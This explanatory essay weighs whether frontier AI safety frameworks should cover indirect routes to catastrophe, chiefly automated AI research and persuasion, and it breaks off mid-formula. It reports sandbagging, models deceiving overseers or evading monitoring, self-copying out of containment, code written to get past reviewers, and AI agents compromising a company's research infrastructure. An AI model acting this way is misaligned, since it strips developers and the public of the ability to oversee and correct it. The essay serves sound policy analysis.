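# Should frontier AI safety frameworks cover indirect catastrophic pathways such as automated AI research and persuasion?

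## How safety frameworks decide which risks to cover

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models states which extreme dangers it tests them for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Under each, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must have protections in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further.

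Companies deal with most harmful uses of AI through usage rules, filters and teams that investigate abuse. A safety framework adds another layer for a few risks grave enough to justify holding back a product. Meta and OpenAI have both published their tests for choosing these risks, called inclusion criteria. Some indirect risks do not clearly fit those tests. A model that speeds up AI research or persuades people at scale would not cause a catastrophe by itself, but it could make a later one more likely.

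According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, at about the same time as METR, a research organisation, published a primer on the idea. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many other companies followed after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By June 2025, "more than a dozen" companies had a framework, according to the Forum.

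In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve frameworks and scored each against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%. Much of the shortfall came from vague wording, such as promises to "consider" a pause, which makes it hard for an outsider to predict what a company would do. A framework can therefore cover a risk without the company promising anything very definite about it.

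### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a specified harm. In the threat model for biology, roughly, a small group with only basic technical training wants to attack people with a known pathogen. A capable model supplies the expertise they lack and helps them when their laboratory work goes wrong. Groups that would have failed without the model now succeed, so biological terrorism becomes more likely and more frequent.

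OpenAI then tests whether a model could play that part. Specialists write questions that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and the company also checks whether the model can use outside tools, for example to order materials online. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests come first, with pass marks fixed in advance. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments, can follow if those results need confirming. OpenAI treats any one result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

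The company compares the results with a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers a response. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

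Each threshold requires its own safeguards. At High, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and, before releasing it, protect it against misuse. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, monitor use to catch attackers early, or give access only to people it trusts. At Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

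A High rating does not by itself block a release. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between a threshold at which a capability becomes worrying and a later one at which the company judges whether the model is acceptable with its safeguards in place. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes that judgement first. It reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee.

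The procedure has already led to a High rating for biological risk. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might pose a higher bioweapons risk, and ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July, received that rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### The inclusion criteria

All of this is expensive and can delay or stop a product, so the criteria for covering a risk are strict. Meta (2025) set four in the first version of its framework, published in February: a risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". In April, OpenAI adopted five, crediting Meta's list as a partial source: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The Frontier Model Forum's June report lists four "features" under other names, which it offers as a description of where frameworks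 are most useful. Meta and OpenAI exclude any risk that fails even one of their criteria.

A risk counts as plausible only if someone can describe a causal pathway from the model to the harm. Meta also requires at least one scenario along the pathway that its staff can simulate. Requiring a pathway excludes general worries about powerful AI that come with no account of how the harm would happen. Meta wrote that it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks". A plausible risk can still be unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls plausibility credibility, accepts this and holds that some unlikely scenarios belong in a framework because they would be so bad. It also concedes that developers have little evidence for judging such pathways, and leaves them to balance realism and speculation.

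Only OpenAI lists measurability as a separate criterion. The company must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track a model's potential to cause the harm. A risk with a clear causal pathway can therefore be left out because nobody knows how to test for it. Nuclear weapons seem to be an example. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and plans to prioritize them in its research, but it does not track them as it tracks biological risks, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical obstacles, especially the difficulty of getting fissile material. Meta's requirement for a scenario it can simulate probably has some of the same effect.

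Severity is the only criterion with numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Bad medical advice from a chatbot and a fraud with a few hundred victims both fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles harms of this size through its other safety work. Meta gives no figure and refers to large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. The Forum suggests severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's economic threshold is about ten times higher than the Forum's, but OpenAI needs only one plausible scenario of that severity to count a whole area of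 capability as meeting the criterion.

A risk is net new if people could not already bring about the same outcome with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". States have been able to make biological weapons for decades but novices have not, so a model that lets a novice make one creates a net new risk. The criterion excludes cases in which a model is merely a convenient substitute for a search engine or a textbook.

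Whether a risk counts as net new depends largely on which existing tools it is compared with. OpenAI suggests a baseline of the tools available in 2021, excluding frontier AI. The alternative is to include the models already on the market and assess only marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both. A fixed baseline could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors are less careful, while a moving baseline invites "risk creep", in which each release seems harmless compared with the last but the total risk grows. OpenAI's framework combines elements of both approaches. Because its baseline excludes frontier AI, a rival's release cannot stop a risk from being net new. But OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must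 announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

The remaining requirement is that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A harm qualifies if people feel it at once, and a slower one qualifies if no feasible measure could put it right. A transmissible pathogen arguably meets both conditions. The requirement excludes damage that builds gradually and that governments, companies or the public could correct along the way, because a company can respond to such damage after the fact and has less need of a barrier beforehand. The Forum likewise says that the risks suited to frameworks usually give too little warning for a reaction to work.

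This last criterion concerns only how fast the harm arrives after the outcome is realised and whether anyone can undo it. Meta and OpenAI both mark that starting point with the word "once". The criterion applies regardless of how long the route to the outcome was or how many other people and events it passed through. None of the criteria explicitly limits the number of steps between a model and a catastrophe. Meta set such a limit separately, in its statement of scope, where it confined the 2025 framework to outcomes that could arise "as a direct result" of developing or releasing the model.

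### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI sorts capabilities into two classes. Those that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research. OpenAI applies its full procedure of tests, thresholds and required safeguards to these categories.

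Capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but fail at least one criterion can become Research Categories. The 2025 framework has five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources on its own
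- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these areas, work on ways of measuring them, and publish summaries of its findings where it can. These areas have no High or Critical thresholds, but several affect decisions about the Tracked Categories. For example, if OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it must either find a way around it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

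OpenAI gives two reasons why capabilities might belong in this class. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Directness is not one of the five criteria, but OpenAI uses it to describe some capabilities that don't meet them.

OpenAI has not applied its criteria evenly. The danger it describes under self-improvement is a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities that outsiders and the company itself would struggle to track, with severe consequences that it calls hard to predict. This is much less specific than the danger of a novice with a pathogen, but OpenAI still made self-improvement a Tracked Category in April 2025, arguing that the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. In the same revision it removed persuasion from the framework, making it neither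 a Tracked nor a Research Category. The criteria evidently leave room for judgement, since OpenAI kept one capability and dropped the other although both are some distance from the final harm.

### Meta's revision of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 document in April 2026, kept all four criteria but reworded one. The 2025 version counted an outcome as net new if people could not achieve it with "existing tools and resources". Read literally, that included AI models already available, so a risk could have dropped out of the framework as soon as another company released a model that posed it. The new wording compares the outcome with what people can do without general-purpose AI, which fixes this problem and brings Meta close to OpenAI's position.

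Meta also notes that its criteria leave out catastrophic harms that may unfold gradually or that people may be able to partly remedy. It calls these harms serious and assigns them to other safety processes.

The larger change is a new domain called Loss of Control, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta treats the failure of the mechanisms people use to direct or shut down an AI system as the outcome to prevent, and assumes that it would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. The domain includes automated AI research as a capability that could make new abilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them. Meta's written criteria for choosing risks have barely changed, but it now covers a danger without specifying the final harm. It has also loosened its test for a serious rating. A model once had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to reach the top threshold, but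 now it is generally enough that it could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the result.

Meta also lists outcomes that it considers potentially catastrophic but cannot yet evaluate well enough to include. These include radiological and nuclear risks, and physical autonomy, meaning AI that operates drones, robots or infrastructure such as power grids. The remaining entries are further ways of losing control. An AI system might escape containment, for instance by copying itself out of the company's computers, or people might lose the capacity to oversee AI as they come to depend on it and their own skills fade. Meta acknowledges that this loss of oversight could be gradual, which makes it hard to fit under a criterion written for sudden or irreparable harms.

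### What the frameworks cover now

OpenAI's list may change soon. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It had just had a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from 2023. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for safeguards during training as work in progress.

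In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. Its bar for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI describes as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The document has graded capability tiers for the other risks it covers but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

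The table shows these documents alongside the Frontier Model Forum's list of three risk domains on which its members were converging in June 2025. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three, and members are free to cover other domains.

| Document | Automated AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025, under revision) | Yes, as a Tracked Category | No |
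| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes, under loss of control | Yes, as harmful manipulation, but with no tiers |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Yes, under Loss of Control | No separate domain; large-scale scams come under cybersecurity |
| Frontier Model Forum, shared domains (June 2025) | Yes, under advanced autonomous behaviour | Not on the list |

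## Direct and indirect pathways to catastrophe

Meta limited its 2025 framework to direct results without explaining what makes a result direct. A workable definition depends on the model's role in the harm. In a direct pathway, someone uses the model to produce the catastrophe itself, as when a terrorist group uses its answers about a pathogen to make a weapon. In an indirect pathway, the model changes conditions in a way that makes a later catastrophe, caused by other means, more likely or harder to stop. For example, a company might use one model to design another, and only the new model would be able to help the terrorists or escape human control.

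Directness is different from speed, though people often confuse the two. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are sudden and very large, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller risks compound and cascade over time. Many indirect pathways are accumulative, but some are fast. For example, a model could switch off its developer's monitoring software in seconds, but the harm would depend on what happened next.

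### Three kinds of indirect pathway

A model can also contribute to catastrophe indirectly by helping to bring about a more dangerous later system. Automated AI research is the main example, and theft is another. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) points out that stealing one generation of a model might make it easier to steal the next. A model that is good at hacking could therefore help thieves steal a much more capable successor.

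**Some indirect pathways weaken safeguards against other risks.** Suppose a company's model could explain how to make a pathogen, but filters block those answers. Anything that disables the filters raises the biological risk, even if it has nothing to do with biology. In an example from Karnofsky, an AI system persuades a company's employees to get around the company's safety and security protections. A safeguard usually covers several risks, so its failure can raise all of them together.

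**Weakening society's ability to respond.** Governments, hospitals and news organisations limit the damage when something goes wrong. They might do this less well if officials had come to rely on AI systems that they could not check, or if much of the public had stopped believing official warnings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a formula that helps here. In simplified symbols, it is

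P(E) = p(1 − Q) + r

E is a permanent disaster for humanity, such as extinction. The chance of a severe catastrophe is p, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids E if that catastrophe happens. The last term, r, covers routes to E that involve no such catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control over events. In an invented example that ignores r, p is 2% and Q is 90%, so the risk of E is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. If society becomes less resilient and Q falls to 80%, the risk doubles to 0.4%, even though p has not changed. The formula shows where an effect of AI on Q would enter the calculation, but it is only an identity, as the paper acknowledges, and cannot show that AI has such an effect.

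One capability can work in more than one of these ways. For example, automated AI research might produce a more dangerous system, and do so too quickly for anyone to test it properly.

### Hard cases

The line between direct and indirect is less clear than these definitions suggest. AI help with a biological weapon is the standard example of a direct risk, but a person still has to want to kill, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the agent. Karnofsky concludes that "No AI risk is only about AI", noting that tight enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might keep this risk low whatever AI systems could do.

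In the same document that contained its "direct result" limit, Meta acknowledged that the route to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and has many elements outside the model. Its solution was to test whether the model could get an attacker past one essential part of the route. If it could not, the catastrophe remained out of reach. If it could, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers further along. So even in a framework restricted to direct results, Meta was testing a model's contribution to one step of a longer route.

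Cybersecurity is harder to classify because it includes both kinds of pathway. A model that attacks a power grid is a direct danger. But OpenAI also tracks cyber capabilities because a model that has them and can act on its own for long periods might break out of the restricted environments in which the company runs it, or get past its monitoring. That could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This indirect pathway, which works by weakening safeguards, belongs to one of the best-established categories in any framework.

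OpenAI takes another approach with its Research Categories, which include some capabilities that cause no direct harm. If a model is rated High for biology and can also sabotage its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the biological safeguards would withstand the sabotage. In this case, the indirect capability matters because of a direct risk that the company already tracks.

Meta's 2026 revision removed the mention of direct results from its statement of scope, but its glossary still defines catastrophic outcomes as ones that could come about "as a direct result of access to Frontier AI". For loss of control, Meta found that many routes to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it tests for threats to two of these mechanisms instead of tracing each route to its end. The two are its ability to understand a model before deployment and its ability to oversee the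 model in operation.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, defines a catastrophic risk as one to which the developer's model will "materially contribute". Expert-level help in creating a weapon counts, even though a person must use the weapon. Developers must also address risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The harm must come from a single incident involving a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that a model commits without supervision, or a model evading control, which seems to exclude most gradual damage to society. The law may cover harm caused through a later model, since a developer's use of one model could contribute to an incident involving another, but that reading is untested.

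An earlier proposed version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Few indirect pathways would meet that standard, and some direct ones might not either. The final act is closer to California's. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, it excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

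These cases suggest that counting intervening steps is a poor way to separate direct and indirect pathways. The bioweapon case probably feels direct because the help is specific to the harm. Instructions for growing a pathogen have few other uses for a novice, while a model that speeds up AI research speeds up good and bad projects alike. This difference affects how well a company can test for a danger and what it gives up by restricting the model, but it does not determine whether the danger is real.

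### The argument for inclusion

The general case for putting indirect pathways into safety frameworks has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety frameworks exist to reduce the chance of catastrophe.
2. Causal distance alone does not make a catastrophe less likely.
3. Developers can act on some indirect pathways only at an early stage.
4. The developer controls at least one step in those pathways.
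5. Those pathways therefore belong in safety frameworks.

A critic can accept that indirect risks are serious and still object to the first premise. A framework is a specialised tool, and Meta described its own as one component of a wider governance programme. Karnofsky holds that commitments of this type suit risks such as model theft by a foreign state, where the remedy is difficult and takes long preparation. If a quick and easy measure would be enough, the company can take it without setting thresholds and running tests.

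This is a good reason to narrow the premise, but doing so selects risks by their remedies. Automated AI research seems to qualify, because a developer would need strong security and reliable ways of overseeing its models, and both take years to build. Overreliance on AI in government may not qualify, because the main remedies are staff training and rules for how governments buy and use software, and holding back one model would do little.

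### Chains of probabilities

The second premise is consistent with the fact that each extra step gives a pathway another chance to fail. A longer pathway is less likely than a shorter one if all their steps are equally likely, but a particular indirect risk can still be at least as large as a particular direct one if its steps are individually more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of greatly accelerating AI research. If it does, there is a 5% chance that the result is a system its developer cannot control. If that happens, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives an indirect risk of 0.1%. A company that takes precautions against a direct risk of 0.1% cannot dismiss this indirect risk as less likely.

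Nobody knows the three numbers. If each may be wrong by a factor of three, their product may be wrong by a factor of 27.

| Invented estimates | Acceleration | Uncontrolled system | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Each three times higher | 30% | 15% | 60% | 2.7% |
| Each three times lower | 3.3% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.004% |

The true risk could be as low as about 0.004% or as high as about 2.7%. With a single direct estimate and the same threefold error, the range would be 0.03% to 0.3%.

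Supporters of inclusion can point to the top of the range, and treating an uncertain risk as zero would be a mistake. Uncertainty of this kind raises the average risk, because the high cases add more than the low cases subtract. If each factor is equally likely to be a third of the central figure, equal to it, or three times as large, and the errors are independent, the average product is about 0.3%, three times the central estimate.

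Sceptics can reply that a third of that average comes from the one combination in which all three estimates were too low, and nobody can check whether that combination is realistic. The errors may not be independent, because someone who expects AI to advance very quickly will tend to give high figures for every step. A company could also justify including a risk in its framework, or leaving it out, by adjusting each estimate slightly, without any one adjustment looking unreasonable. The calculation is therefore a much better reason to investigate an indirect risk than to set a particular threshold.

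Direct risks have some of the same weakness. The "direct" 0.1% is itself the product of several probabilities, including the chance that a dangerous group exists and the chance that its laboratory work succeeds. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists biological attacks, energy failures, infrastructure disruption and military escalation as possible AI catastrophes, and notes that the distribution of losses for each is unknown. Still, researchers can watch novices try a laboratory task and can study past attacks and epidemics, whereas they have much less evidence for estimating how a company would cope with a system more capable than any yet built.

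Without such data, researchers have asked experts. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which 272 specialists judged 24 AI risks over three rounds. The risks they expected to cause the most severe harm between 2025 and 2030 included weapons and cyberattacks, but also competitive dynamics, meaning a race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety. A race harms people only through what the competitors build or neglect, so these experts apparently did not rank a risk low just because it was indirect. Their answers are still opinions. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, which may reflect how people answer such questions as much as the risks themselves.

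A more basic objection is that almost anything can be linked to a catastrophe through a chain of events. A good translation model helps scientists share results, some of the results improve computer chips, and better chips train more dangerous AI. If such a link were enough for inclusion, a framework would have to cover every useful capability. The premise that distance doesn't matter doesn't exclude such cases, so supporters of inclusion need a further criterion. One option is to require a material contribution, as California does, meaning that the catastrophe would be noticeably less likely without the model. The translation model wouldn't meet this requirement because scientists already have other ways to share results. A framework can also require that the chain include at least one step the company can test.

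Even after this filtering, it may be unclear whether a capability raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. A model that accelerates AI research may also accelerate safety research. Karnofsky similarly says that cyber capabilities might help defenders at least as much as attackers, though he adds that nobody can be sure of this in the short run. The chain in the table includes only the ways in which acceleration could cause harm. A fair estimate would subtract the catastrophes that faster research prevents, and some indirect pathways might then turn out to reduce risk overall. This problem is much smaller for direct pathways, such as advice on growing a pathogen.

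### Later checkpoints and double counting

Probably the best objection to the third premise, that some pathways require early action, is that if the danger lies in a later model, a company can test that model when it exists. The later model will face the same tests for biological and cyber capabilities as any other, and by then the company will know far more about it. Outsiders may also adapt. Karnofsky describes how early cases of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses became enormous. He therefore asks whether a capability would still be very damaging after people had seen it and responded.

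A company could also count the same risk twice. Suppose a future system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the company assigns that 1% both to the system and to the earlier model that helped build it, the total comes to 2%. The company might then put safeguards on the earlier model that only duplicate those the later system will need.

Both objections rest on the assumption that the later checkpoint works equally well whatever the earlier model has done. Suppose, in another invented example, that the next system has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the company's tests miss one dangerous system in ten. The risk that a dangerous system passes is then 1%. If the earlier model speeds up development so much that the tests miss four in ten, that risk rises to 4%. The original 1% is already attributed to the next system and shouldn't be counted again, but the extra three percentage points come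 from the earlier model's effect on the tests. Early coverage should be judged by how much of this extra risk it can remove.

A checkpoint could become less reliable for several reasons. Stelling and colleagues note that other high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. They doubt this will work for AI, since some harms may be irreversible and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. They add that advanced systems could undermine risk management by hiding dangerous abilities in tests or getting around restrictions. Banks can learn from early fraud because the first cases are small and leave the banks' controls intact, but an AI company might get no such warning from a model that could conceal its abilities.

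Companies may also come to rely on earlier models to check newer ones. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expected models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". A fault in one model could then weaken the defences against the next, and testing only the newer model might not reveal the fault.

OpenAI's actions that month show what protecting the checkpoint can involve. After the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, it paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI took these steps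 while its models were still inside the company, when a check just before release would have come too late.

The example gives limited support to the third premise. OpenAI acted only after an incident, and under a category that the direct danger of cyberattacks would have justified anyway. The example is good evidence that a company can and will respond to threats to its own safeguards, but it provides little evidence about pathways in which society slowly becomes less able to respond.

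Early coverage also gives developers time to prepare. OpenAI presents its High threshold for self-improvement mainly as a preparation stage. It expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants to have made significant progress on them at High. The only safeguard it specifically requires at High is stronger security. This avoids most of the double counting, because OpenAI starts the slowest work early without applying the later model's safeguards to the earlier one.

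Other proposals are similar. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) recommends using abilities that precede dangerous ones to make existing thresholds easier to apply. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Karnofsky uses one capability as a warning sign for others. He left some possible thresholds off his list because another threshold would provide warning of the same danger, and he focused on AI research among the many fields AI might automate. An early threshold of this kind can replace several later ones, which makes a framework shorter.

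Some options may also disappear if nobody prepares them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours controlling the pace at which AI takes over AI research and warns that, without preparation now, this strategy "will be impossible to implement". The proposal, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also published, leaves open whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks. It therefore recommends steps that would require little sacrifice or be useful even if automated AI research turned out to be unlikely or harmless. This is a sensible response to the 27-fold error in the earlier example, because a measure that sacrifices little if the chain is wrong does not require a precise probability. This reasoning offers less support for halting development, which would sacrifice a lot if the chain is wrong.

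### Intervening actors

The fourth premise is that the developer controls a step on the pathway to catastrophe. Critics can accept this and still argue that others are responsible, because other people make free choices between the model and the catastrophe. For example, an engineer might deploy an unsafe successor, or an official might ignore a warning. The law often treats someone else's deliberate act as breaking the chain of responsibility, and it can seem unfair to restrict a company's product because of what others may do later.

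But this objection would also exclude bioweapons from the frameworks, since a terrorist who uses one also makes a deliberate choice. The frameworks are already based on the assumption that developers should take precautions against foreseeable misuse by others. Several parties can also share the blame for a harm, and a framework is meant more to prevent harm than to assign blame afterwards. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it.

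The objection is weakest for automated AI research, because the intervening actor is often the developer itself. The company that builds the first model usually decides whether to let it work on the next one, how closely to supervise it and whether to deploy the result. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) recommend minimum safeguards for developers whose AI agents have begun to automate much of their AI development. They start from a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The developer controls whether to give that approval, at least until someone steals the model or the company publishes it.

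Developers have less control over harms that depend on how society responds. A developer can limit what its model will write and who may use it, but not how broadcasters, political campaigns and voters behave afterwards. Competitors may also offer the same capability, so that one company's restraint changes little. This problem affects direct risks too, although a dangerous capability is easier to contain when only a few companies have it than when many ordinary products share it.

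The argument therefore supports covering some indirect pathways much more strongly than others. It is strongest where a developer can damage its own later checks and is also the one able to protect them. Even there, the conclusion needs a fifth premise, that covering the pathway is worth the attention it takes, the delay it causes and the benefits lost. For automated AI research, whether that premise holds depends on how likely a dangerous acceleration is and how it would unfold.

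## How automated AI research could lead to catastrophe

In automated AI research, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results with little human labour. If they also design and train their own successors, and the successors do the same, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes the company's use of its Claude models up to May 2026, concluded that AI had not reached this point and might not, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

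Most of the dangers could arise while a company's staff still choose every project, if AI made the company's research fast enough.

### Safeguards that arrive too late

To build a safeguard, a developer has to notice a danger, work out a response, test it and deploy it. Faster AI research leaves less time for these steps and may not make them any quicker.

Suppose each generation of a company's models brings a new danger, and the safeguard against it takes six months to build. If a generation lasts 12 months, the safeguard is ready six months before the next model arrives. If AI makes research five times faster, a generation lasts only 2.4 months. The company then replaces the model twice before the safeguard is ready, and the newer models may have abilities that the safeguard was not designed for.

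The company could wait for the safeguard before starting the next model, but waiting would now mean forgoing two and a half generations of progress, which a competitor that does not wait might make instead.

Defenders outside the company may be slower still. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, faster than the people responsible for the software could patch them. Governments can speed up even less, since elections and legislation follow their own timetables.

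### Fewer people checking the work

A large research project employs many people, and any of them can notice a mistake or object to a plan. As AI does more of the research, each person has more AI work to supervise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an AI agent's running time as a workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

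At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. The company now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes. Anthropic tested the tool on past incidents on its website and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. That is an improvement, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but most would still have gotten through. The test also covered only accidental bugs, so it provides little evidence about whether the tool would catch code that an AI system had written to get past a reviewer.

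Informal checks are disappearing too. OpenAI's researchers post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours, because agents now solve many of the problems. This saves time, but colleagues also used to hear about odd results through those conversations. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

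### Misaligned systems that shape their successors

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A misaligned chatbot can mislead its users, but a misaligned system that does AI research could also affect what the next model learns. It might write the training data, design the safety tests or build the monitoring software. It could do damage without planning to. For example, a system that tends to exaggerate its results could reward the same habit in its successor because the exaggerated results looked better.

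Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". It also considers the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find solutions that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they can't.

The outcome depends on whether each generation removes more faults than it adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model behaves dangerously in one task out of 1,000. After ten generations, that rate would be about one in 17 if it rose by 50% each generation, or about one in a million if it fell by 50% each time. At the faster pace in the earlier example, ten generations take two years instead of ten, so people would have much less time to find out whether the rate was rising or falling.

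In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. Changing a later model's aims would be much harder than breaking into that infrastructure, and would require a more capable and probably more persistent system.

### Spread to more actors

Building an advanced model currently takes a large team of scarce experts. If AI systems could do their work, a group that gained access to such a system or stole it would need far fewer experts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI system able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the system itself. If a developer released such a system's weights openly, others could obtain it without stealing it.

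A small group would still need many chips, but research also reduces the number required, because better software gets the same performance from less computing power. Ten doublings of efficiency would cut the requirement to about a thousandth. Many more organisations, including some with no safety staff, might then be able to train a model that only a few companies can train today.

### A decisive lead

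Acceleration could also have the opposite effect and concentrate power in one company or state. In the earlier example, a six-month lead equals half a generation when a generation lasts 12 months but two and a half generations when it lasts 2.4 months, so the same delay leaves the follower much further behind in capability. A leader with a large enough advantage might break into its rivals' computers, and a government might use that advantage for what Anthropic calls "authoritarian surveillance of whole populations". Company and government leaders who once needed hundreds of researchers to cooperate would also need fewer, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse.

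Outsiders might not notice in time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have more powerful models internally than the public ones. Anthropic adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. A company that suspects its rivals of doing so has a reason to cut its own safety work, which would make the other dangers worse.

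Preventing theft helps limit the spread of dangerous AI, but it does nothing to stop a developer from gaining a decisive lead and may even prolong that lead. A developer worried about both risks needs good security and some outside check on its own power.

### The feedback loop

How severe these problems become depends on how much research speeds up. Economists have a standard way of modelling this. Let A be software efficiency, the performance that a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

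growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

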